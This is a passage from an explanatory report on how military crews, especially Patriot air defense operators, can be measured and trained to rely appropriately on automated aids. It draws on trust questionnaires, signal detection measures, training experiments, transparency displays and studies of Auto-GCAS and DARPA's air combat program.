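A label that is right half the time may still justify a shot, depending on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a "hostile" label is right. If the crew fires, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has shot at a friendly aircraft. If it holds fire, there is a probability of p that it has let a threat through. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the mistake gives the expected cost of each choice, and firing is cheaper when:

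p > cost of a wrong shot ÷ (cost of a wrong shot + cost of a missed threat)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which is exactly the value of p for the "hostile" label in the table's first row. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, perhaps because the missile could carry a chemical warhead, the crew should fire whenever p is above 10 percent. If a wrong shot is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80 percent, so the crew should hold fire on a track labeled "hostile" when 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile but fire when 500 are.

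Two crews can therefore place the same, correct amount of trust in an aid and still be right to act differently. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, similarly argues that appropriate reliance requires both trust that responds to evidence about the system and actions that suit the risk.

A lieutenant with a minute to decide can't work out how many lives on the ground would justify risking a pilot's. Commanders have to settle this beforehand through the rules of engagement, which imply some ratio between the two losses even if nobody writes it down. When the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without permission in 2003, it in effect gave much more weight to avoiding a wrong shot.

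The formula also leaves out the option of looking for more evidence. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a track is a real missile, and asks battalion whether a different kind of sensor saw a launch. If that sensor detects 90 percent of real launches and wrongly reports one for 10 percent of false tracks, a "yes" raises the probability to 90 percent and a "no" lowers it to 10 percent. The question is worth asking if there is time. A report from a neighboring Patriot battery affected by the same interference should hardly change the probability.

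### Asking people how much they trust a system

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 measures of trust. Researchers most often used questions they had written for their own experiments, typically a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Such questions are quick, but the results are hard to compare across studies.

The most popular published questionnaire is a checklist that Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. People rate 12 statements, some about trust, such as whether the system is reliable, and others about distrust, such as whether it is deceptive. Researchers can reverse the distrust ratings and combine all 12 into one score. According to Kohn and colleagues, later studies found that the checklist was less sensitive than other measures and biased toward positive answers. It also treats distrust as the opposite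 of trust, although some evidence suggests that the two are separate and that a person can feel both at once.

A questionnaire can show that trust rose after a lesson, but not that it reached the right level, because a score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate. Trainers could instead ask soldiers to estimate the chance that a particular label is right. If soldiers are well calibrated, about 80 percent of the labels they rate at 80 percent will be correct. Comparing the estimates across functions and conditions would also test resolution and specificity.

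Questionnaire scores also predict behavior poorly. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so someone who reports more trust than a colleague does not necessarily depend on the system more.

Lee and See recount an older study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and the others detected 18.7 percent, the opposite of what the questionnaire was meant to predict. On that evidence, an air defense unit that screened out high scorers would have lost its best monitors.

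Newer scales for trust in AI have some of the same problems. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) checked its scale mostly against what people said about themselves. Scores correlated with how often people reported using generative AI (0.44) and with signs of addiction to it (0.38), so a high score is weak evidence of good judgment.

*Beyond AI Literacy* describes a more useful test, in which McGrath and colleagues tried a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version on AI applications. Scores on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. A crew could answer three questions between simulated battles, which would help trainers see whether soldiers had noticed a change in the system. But according to the review, a trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

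### Watching what people do

Researchers can also infer trust from behavior, by counting how often people follow the automation's advice, take over from it or double-check it. These measures don't rely on self-reports and rarely interrupt the task. But Kohn and colleagues point out that each of these behaviors can have causes other than trust. Busy people may go along with a system because they have no attention to spare, and some evidence suggests that bored people check it more. Both effects could appear in a Patriot crew, which may be bored and then overloaded within the same shift.

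Timing is especially hard to interpret. Researchers treat a quick decision to follow a recommendation as a sign of trust, but they may also treat a slow reaction to an alarm as one, on the theory that a person who trusted the system was not prepared to act.

Averages can hide whether a soldier got the most important decision right. A soldier who accepts four out of five labels has an acceptance rate of 80 percent, whether the rejected label was a dangerous error or correctly identified the only real missile of the day.

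Physiological measures have the advantage of recording people's reactions continuously. Eye trackers show how often and how long a person looks at the part of the screen that the automation controls. Fewer looks suggest more trust. Kohn and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a supplement to other measures. However, looking at the screen does not prove that a person understands it, since the crew that shot down the Tornado was also looking at its track.

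Heart rate and skin conductance reflect stress, which should be lower when people work with a machine they trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as a main measure, partly because the results have been weak or mixed. Another problem in air defense is that an approaching missile would raise a crew's heart rate however much they trusted the system. Brain recordings might come closer to measuring the attitude itself, but researchers are still working out how to use them for trust in machines.

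### Separate scores for right and wrong advice

To judge whether reliance is appropriate, an evaluator has to know whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that took this into account. In 20 of them, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The informative cases are those in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these into four outcomes:

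| First decision | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Simpler measures count good and bad changes of mind together. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses two of them. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move toward the AI's answer. A soldier who thinks a track is 40 percent likely to be hostile, sees an AI estimate of 80 percent and settles on 60 percent has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. Whether that was sensible depends on whether the AI's estimate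 was well founded.

Even a score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines trials with correct advice and trials with wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI drew on several kinds of data and gave correct advice on 75 percent of trials. The score was the share of trials on which people accepted correct advice or overrode wrong advice. People scored 61.8 percent when they saw only the AI's overall advice, and 66.9 percent when they also saw explanations and separate advice based on each kind of data.

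This happened because people followed the AI more often, not because they judged its advice better. Across the whole experiment, they overrode correct advice on 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 percent. The AI was right on 75 percent of trials, so they accepted about 72 percent of its correct advice and 61 percent of its wrong advice. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 75 percent, higher than any of the groups, without catching a single error.

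Signal detection theory measures people's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general willingness to accept advice. Its measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), converts the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell them apart. Accepting 72 percent of right advice and 61 percent of wrong advice gives a d′ of about 0.3, while accepting 90 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice would give about 2.6. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the extra information made people more willing to accept advice but no better at telling whether it was right.

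A training program could use the same two rates for crews and apply the cost rule to set how cautious they should be. But it would need many wrong labels to measure how well a crew catches them. If a crew catches nine out of 10, its true rate could plausibly lie between 56 and almost 100 percent. Adding more wrong labels would make the estimate more precise, but it would also teach the crew to expect errors far more often than they occur in combat.

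Patriot also doesn't fit the usual experiment well, because the software's label appears before the crew has made its own decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that could help by comparing people who received advice with a control group who did not. Suppose 40 percent of crews working without the label would disagree with it, but only 10 percent disagree after seeing it. Seeing the label has then changed the decision of three-quarters of the crews who would have disagreed. Trainers would need to calculate this separately for right and wrong labels, and run each scenario with some crews who don't see the label.

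The existing experiments are weak evidence of how soldiers would perform. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used novices, and that few experiments in the field track how reliance shifts as people gain experience or the system's performance changes. In most experiments, participants accept or reject an answer that is clearly right or wrong. Generative AI often produces work with no single correct version, such as a plan, and Raees and Papangelis say researchers have barely begun to measure appropriate reliance on it.

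### Does "trust" explain anything?

Some critics doubt that trust and complacency belong in the science. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) called complacency a "folk model," an everyday idea that researchers present as an explanation. They argued that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking behavior into things researchers can measure. They also argued that no evidence could prove these ideas wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferring uncertain states of mind and more on describing performance.

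*The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later essay on the same side, cites John Flach's warning that such models are circular. An investigator might conclude that a crew lost situation awareness because it was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that loss.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports trust, workload and situation awareness as scientific concepts. They argued that all three are distinct from performance, that researchers can measure them through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings, and that evidence can disprove claims about them.

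The complacency questionnaire supports that last point, because people with high scores were expected to miss more failures but caught more. The low correlation between trust and dependence also counts against the idea that trust is just another name for behavior. This defense is awkward, though, because it also means that a trainer can learn little about what people will do from how much they trust a system. Sheridan, one of the three defenders, acknowledged in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019) that trust still has no agreed definition.

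The critics have a stronger case when explaining accidents. Nobody had measured how much the Patriot crews trusted the system before the two shootdowns. Missing codes, a missing communications link and overly broad classification criteria explain the loss of the Tornado in more detail than "blind faith" does, and each suggests a different remedy. Complacency is a more useful idea if trainers decide beforehand how often a crew should check a particular kind of label, and then count the checks.

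Trust ratings can still help trainers choose a remedy. A soldier who keeps accepting wrong labels and reports high trust probably needs to learn where the system fails. A soldier who reports doubts but accepts the labels anyway may not know how to stop an engagement, or may believe commanders would punish anyone who did.

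## Training people when to rely on a machine

Soldiers who accept too many wrong labels could take a general course on AI, hear a briefing on their own system's faults, or practice catching its mistakes. Researchers have tested some version of each remedy, mostly on students and over a few hours. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the earlier experiments and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that experts are prone to both. But some of Manzey's own experiments show that the right kind of practice makes people much less likely to follow bad advice.

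### General knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified airplanes in a national-security scenario, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

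Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone, so this curve may not describe how one person learns. Respondents who knew a lot about AI may also have differed from the others in education or in how carefully they took the survey. If the curve does describe how one person learns, a one-hour introduction to AI could turn a skeptical soldier into an overconfident one.

Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job in a real force, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. That is reasonable for judging a single picture on a screen, but it leaves out much of what affects a Patriot crew. Respondents were new to the aid, so the survey cannot show how people behave after months of seeing a system be right. They also had no crewmates to agree with and no commander who expected them to fire early,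 and nobody's life depended on their answers.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with future officers. It tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less biased and their trust was better calibrated. West Point teaches all cadets something about AI and about decisions in war, which might explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it.

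Several other explanations are possible. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The last responses from the public also came nearly two years before the cadets', when far fewer people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. Cadets are not yet operators, so this study, like the original, doesn't show the effects of long shifts or working in a crew.

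### Telling people where the aid fails

A more specific lesson would cover the faults of the system the soldier actually uses. Hawley and colleagues drew on the idea of situation-specific trust from a 1997 paper by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman. Operators learn to recognize the conditions in which the automation does well, rely on it there, and doubt it in others. Following Lee and See, Hawley's team wanted the training to cover how reliable the system is, what causes its failures, and which conditions of use lead to them. For false missile tracks, crews would learn roughly how often they appear, how interference between radars produces them, and what arrangement of nearby radars makes interference likely.

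Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this kind of training on air traffic controllers. They used a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group learned this beforehand and, as intended, trusted the tool less in those scenarios, but did no better overall. Its members reported more conflicts, both real and imagined, so they were readier to raise an alarm but no better at telling when one was needed. Surprisingly for people taught about the tool's weaknesses, they were also more likely in general to accept its judgments without question, though that was usually the right thing to do.

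A later experiment found a benefit only for busy people. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 volunteers at an FAA research center to reroute aircraft around storms. The volunteers had four minutes to redirect five flights while watching for congestion and answering messages. Software recommended routes, which usually included the best one in some scenarios and never did in others.

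All 16 participants heard that the software's reliability would vary. Eight also saw three extra slides explaining that one algorithm worked well for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights, and they kept a reference card. The two groups scored about the same when the side tasks were light, but the group that had seen the slides did better when the tasks were heavy. People with time to spare could check every recommendation, but those without it needed to know which ones to check, as does a Patriot crew with a minute to decide.

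The volunteers who hadn't seen the slides got the same detailed feedback after every scenario, including how the software's choices compared with their own. The pattern was too complicated for them to work out easily, which suggests that feedback on results is a poor substitute for being told the rule. But the experiment was small, with eight people in each group, and its rule was unrealistically neat. A trained volunteer could tell from two facts on the screen whether the software would be reliable, whereas in combat the conditions that fool a radar may be unknown or may change.

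Before an instructor can teach a rule for when to rely on a machine, someone has to find that rule. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to test its systems until they failed and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Even then, they doubted that well-prepared operators could always make the judgments that situation-specific trust requires. They also cited work by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder (2005) suggesting that an aid with a reliability below about 75 percent is worse than no aid. If a function is that unreliable in some condition, crews should be taught to ignore it in that condition, though repairing it would be better.

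### Explaining why it makes mistakes

Knowing why a machine might err can lead people to rely on it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust, but it also increased the students' reliance on the aid when that reliance was unwarranted.

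This is probably because an explained error looks like an exception. Suppose an instructor tells a Patriot crew that interference can create false missile tracks. The crew might become more careful when another radar is close by, which is the aim. But it might also trust missile symbols whenever there is no interference, even though a broad classification rule or a dead transponder can also mislead the crew. The instructor could reduce this risk by also giving error rates and showing at least one error that the explanation doesn't cover.

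### The first failure

People are most likely to miss an automated system's mistake when it is the first one they have encountered, which researchers call the first-failure effect. Each correct answer raises their trust and makes checking seem less necessary, and checking less does them no harm as long as the machine keeps working.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) measured the effect with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could also call up tank levels and gas flows to check for themselves. All of them practiced finding faults by hand and were told that the aid could fail. One group also saw it miss two of the ten faults that occurred during training.

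In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to catch the tenth fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had already seen the aid miss one. When it missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22 percent and 18 percent. After one real failure, the first group did almost as well as the second, which had experienced its first failure in training, where it did no harm.

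In the final fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with hardly any difference between the groups. Seeing missed alarms had taught students to look at the instruments more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute instead of 14, but it had not taught them to check the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the aid was silent.

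Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003, when the system reported threats that were not there. Crews who practice only on such false alarms may be no better at noticing a missile that the system fails to report.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested whether the benefit of an early failure wears off. In a similar simulation, half of the 88 students got a wrong diagnosis at the start. All of them then got either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

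| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The length of the correct run made no significant difference, but the early error did. Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the effect on their checking lasted longer. They looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92 percent among students who had seen no error. Trainers therefore don't have to keep soldiers distrustful to keep them checking, at least over sessions of up to two hours. It is unknown whether the habit would last through two months of quiet shifts.

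Exposing trainees to failures does not always help either. In another process-control simulation, 40 people trained for three hours on a perfect system or on one that worked only half the time. Which system they trained on made little difference to their later performance or complacency.

In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The researchers call this "looking but not seeing." An instructor who only watched which screens a soldier opened would miss this kind of error.

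### Deciding first, and prompts

One way to make people examine the data properly is to hide the machine's answer until they have given their own. Horowitz and Kahn used this sequence to measure reliance, and it could also serve as an exercise. Soldiers who see a missile symbol first may look for reasons to agree with it. Showing them only the object's speed, height and heading makes them work out what it is, so they have their own answer to compare with the machine's.

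The method takes time, and it can push people toward disuse. When people see an aid's answer only after committing to their own, some stick with theirs even if the aid's is better. Crews could work this way only in a simulator that hides Patriot's labels. The method seems most useful early in training, while soldiers are learning to read the data, and less useful once they have to work at full speed.

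Software could also interrupt a soldier who seems to be relying on the machine wrongly, for example by asking for a second look when someone accepts a missile label without opening the track's data. But such a prompt can respond only to what the software can observe. It would have caught six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, because they skipped readings, and missed the five who didn't. The software would do better to ask the soldier for a reading, such as the track's altitude, before accepting an answer. Of the 77 students who spotted the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

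In an earlier experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that those who noticed a wrong diagnosis spent longer on the readings that contradicted it. Students who looked at the same readings but missed the error did not slow down. A simulator could alert the instructor when a trainee doesn't slow down at such readings. In combat, where nobody knows the right answer yet, frequent prompts would take time the crew may not have, and soldiers would probably learn to click through them.

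### Overcorrecting

All of these methods can make soldiers too suspicious. The danger is greatest with a system that is nearly always right, because soldiers see so many correct labels that they could wrongly reject. The table shows three imaginary soldiers who each see 1,000 labels, 10 of them wrong. The last column gives d′, which measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong.

| Soldier | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels caught | d′ |
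|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 60% | 50 | 4 | 1.4 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 29% | 198 | 7 | 1.4 |
| More discerning | 93% | 20% | 69 | 8 | 2.3 |

The suspicious soldier catches three more errors than the untrained one but also rejects 148 additional correct labels. Training would look successful if instructors counted only the errors caught. If rejecting a label only means asking battalion a question, the extra rejections may be acceptable on a quiet day, but during a missile attack those questions would use up the time needed to fire.

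Untrained people seem more likely to rely on an aid too much (misuse) than too little (disuse). In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students searched 226 slides for camouflaged soldiers, with or without an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse, at 27 percent against 13 percent, whatever the aid's reliability. Most beginners would therefore probably benefit from being more doubtful. But doubt can easily become excessive, since students Dzindolet tested on much the same task came to distrust even good aids after seeing them err.

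Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's shootdown of the Iranian airliner as an example of disuse. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### A sample training block

A training block based on these results could take four half-days in a simulator, plus a test a month later. Nobody has tried this combination, and the numbers are only a starting point.

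| Session | What soldiers do | Machine errors | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classify 30 tracks with the labels hidden, then see the labels | 3 wrong labels | After each track |
| 2 | Work through 24 tracks with labels showing | A wrong label on the third track and an unreported missile at the end | Immediately after each error |
| 3 | Learn when the system is weak, then handle 40 tracks under a heavy workload | 1 error in 20 tracks in good conditions, 5 in 20 in bad ones | After each scenario |
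| 4 | Defend against 30 tracks, mostly real missiles, in automatic mode | 1 friendly jet labeled as a missile | After the battle |
| Test | Judge 40 labels, with no hints | 5 wrong labels, 2 of them of a new kind | After the test |

The first session gives soldiers a basis for disagreeing with the machine. The second follows the Berlin experiment, with an early failure and then 20 correct answers. It also adds a missed threat, because practice with one kind of error may not help with another. The third combines a briefing like the FAA's with the workload at which that briefing helped. The fourth is a saturation attack, to test for disuse. The system's wrong labels should include missiles identified as aircraft and friendly aircraft identified as missiles.

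Over the four sessions, about one track in ten would involve an error. Instructors should say at the start that this rate is probably far higher than in service, and give the best available figure for the real rate.

After each decision, the instructor would show the soldier's answer, the machine's answer, the correct answer, and the piece of data that could have settled the matter. Before seeing that data again, soldiers would say what it had shown, to reveal whether they had looked at it without taking it in. At the end of a scenario, they would see how they would have scored by accepting every label the machine gave. A soldier who keeps scoring below that is making the results worse by overruling the machine.

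Several results would show that the block is failing. If soldiers caught more wrong labels in the test but their d′ had not risen since a similar test before the block, they would only have become more suspicious. If they caught the familiar errors and missed the new kind, they would have memorized a list of errors. If more missiles got through in the fourth session than when the same crews fought a similar battle before training, the block would have taught disuse. And if the soldiers opened the right data but couldn't say what it showed, they would have learned only to look as if they were checking.

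Five wrong labels are too few to assess one soldier, but 20 soldiers would together judge 100. If they caught 80 percent, the true rate would probably be within about eight percentage points of that, though the margin would be somewhat wider because one soldier's answers tend to resemble each other. The soldiers would judge only 40 examples of the new kind of error, so only a large gap would be convincing. A comparison group of another 20 soldiers, trained for the same number of hours in ordinary simulated battles, should also take the test.

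## Using military laboratory research on trust in autonomy

American military laboratories have worked on the same problem with robots, drones and fighter jets. They mostly tried to build machines that are easier to supervise, so an instructor can learn more from their research about what supervisors need to know than about how to teach it. The people studied ranged from fighter pilots, who described a safety system they fly with every day, to volunteers, who played the role of military operators in many of the controlled experiments.

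### What a machine should show its operator

Through the 2010s, the Army Research Laboratory worked on ground robots with universities and companies in the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance. In its research on human-autonomy teaming, the laboratory also studied how one person could direct several machines at once. In 2014 Jessie Chen, a psychologist at the laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model of the information such a machine should give its operator. Their focus was transparency, which is how far a system shows its users what it is doing, why, and how certain it is.

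*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, explains that the model's three levels correspond to Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. The last column of this table applies the levels to an imaginary Patriot display showing a false missile track.

| Level | What the machine shows | Patriot example |
|---|---|---|
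| 1 | Its current state, its goal and what it will do next | Ballistic missile; will fire when a launcher is ready |
| 2 | Its reasons | Speed and path match the stored profile |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how certain it is | Impact near the battery; low confidence because of radar interference |

The first level alone might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley is right that the tactical director had lost track of the system's mode.

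In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model on people who played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted. Participants did eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added the reasons for the agent's recommendation, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage. The third also listed the uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

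The table uses the acceptance and rejection rates that Bhaskara reports. The last two columns are calculated from those rates. The first of these, d′, measures how well people told right advice from wrong, and the second is the share of all missions on which they chose correctly.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 | 68% |
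| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 63 percent of the time, so even with the plainest display, participants did slightly better than they would have by always agreeing. With the fullest display, they accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones. They did not take longer to respond or report a higher workload.

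This is a much better result than in the experiment described earlier, where explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice but no better at judging it. One likely reason is that Mercado's participants had information the agent lacked, so seeing which factors it had used let them notice what was missing. A Patriot crew is in a similar position when it knows that friendly jets are returning and that information isn't in the software.

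The experiment was easier for its participants than combat would be, though. The reasons on the screen were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, and recommendations were wrong often enough to keep people alert. Bhaskara notes that nobody had yet tested whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefit.

Other Army experiments had more mixed results. In one, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. Participants who also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion. When the agent added how old the report was, the improvement disappeared. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* that performance fell and automation bias rose when the agent revealed more of its reasoning. Participants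 may not have known how to interpret an hour-old fog report. Practice could help, since soldiers can learn how quickly each kind of report becomes outdated.

A third experiment used a robot called the Autonomous Squad Member. Participants best understood the robot's reasoning and anticipated its results when the display included the robot's predictions. Those who also saw how uncertain the predictions were did not clearly do better than anyone else. In Mercado's experiment, showing uncertainty had helped people reject wrong advice, so the right amount of information to show seems to depend on the task and on how the screen presents it.

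Chen's group suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the machine's intended action and its expected result. Nobody had tested this, but it is sensible for a crew with a minute to decide. Crews would then learn the reasons for the machine's actions in training, where an instructor can pause a simulated battle and ask what the system will do next, why, and what information it might lack. Soldiers who have answered those questions often enough may still be able to answer them when the screen shows only a symbol.

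### A collision system that pilots came to trust

The Air Force Research Laboratory studied trust in a system that was already in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). Auto-GCAS takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. It protects pilots who have become disoriented or passed out under high acceleration. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, the system was in development by 1983 and "met fierce resistance" from pilots. It had four confirmed saves by 2017, according to the same slides.

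Pilots can switch the collision avoidance system off, so it can save them only if they accept it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they accepted it. The main reason was that it rarely interrupted them without cause. Its designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid a collision.

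To achieve the second aim, engineers had to find out when pilots stop considering an intervention a nuisance. Pilots flew toward the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, to help show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers measured the time between the pilot's pull-up and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground, and called it the nuisance budget. For example, if pilots stopped minding an intervention 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the system could act during those 1.5 seconds without annoying them.

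Pilots gave three other reasons. They had seen the system work in test flights, where it came close to its goal of preventing 98 percent of such crashes. It recovered with the wings-level, 5-G pull-up they had learned to fly themselves. Two chevrons on the display moved toward each other as the aircraft neared the ground, so pilots could tell when the system was about to act.

Test pilots know far more about an aircraft's systems than most of its users, so the researchers also went to operational units. In *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational fighter pilots and linked their trust to their personal characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, reports that the system was first credited with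 saving an aircraft, an F-16 over Syria, while the field research was under way.

That research is a rare record of how trust develops in real use. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concluded after the research's first year that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy skepticism, tended to blame the system's faults on hardware and gained confidence as it saved lives. To the researchers' surprise, pilots said that activations did not harm reputations. This probably helped acceptance, because pilots might switch off a system that embarrassed them in front of their squadron.

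Pilots who blamed the hardware were right to go on trusting the logic if a sensor had failed. But that explanation makes it easy to dismiss a fault in the logic as a maintenance problem, much as Dzindolet's students relied too much on an aid after learning why it made mistakes. The field study also based its finding of appropriate trust on interviews. A count of how often pilots switched the system off, and in what conditions, would be stronger evidence.

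The chevrons also had a drawback. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots would use them to fly closer to the ground than before, treating a last-resort safety system as a combat tool. The field study found that the cue could change how pilots flew. Instructors who demonstrate the system's abilities therefore also have to explain what it should not be used for.

An Air Force instructor could copy much of this by demonstrating the system in safe conditions, explaining its cues and letting pilots discuss real activations. It is harder to apply to Patriot. Auto-GCAS can wait until a crash is nearly certain because the ground is fixed and undisguised. A mistaken activation usually only interrupts the pilot, while a mistaken Patriot launch can kill someone. Pilots also don't have to check Auto-GCAS's decisions during an emergency, since it is meant for moments when they can't. Its record shows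 how skeptics can come to trust a reliable system, but it offers little guidance on how to overrule an unreliable one.

A separate study tested fighter pilots on a task closer to supervision. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust within human machine teams* describes how Lyons and his colleagues gave pilots several simulated drones, one of which was unreliable. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not reduce their trust in the others. Their trust was specific, in Lee and See's terms. Lyons cautioned that this was only one study. If the finding holds, instructors can be frank about one function's faults without ruining crews' confidence in the rest, but they should expect the faulty function to take up much of the crew's attention.

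### Measuring trust in a dogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) went further in its Air Combat Evolution program, which put AI software in control of a fighter during dogfights and left the pilot free to manage the wider battle. By April 2024, AI agents had flown a modified F-16 in practice dogfights with a safety pilot on board. Officials told Breaking Defense that the agents had generally performed well, but kept the win-loss record secret.

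Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021) reported that the contractor SoarTech measured trust for the program's first phase. SoarTech aimed to estimate a pilot's trust during the fight, compare it with how well the autonomy was performing, and adjust the display when the two diverged. It based the estimate on heart rate, eye movements, how much attention the pilot gave to other tasks, and whether the pilot took back control.

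The slides for Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, set out a definition of overtrust from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It compares three probabilities: that the pilot would succeed, that the machine would succeed, and the pilot's own guess about the machine. A pilot overtrusts the machine when:

guess about the machine > pilot's chance of success > machine's chance of success

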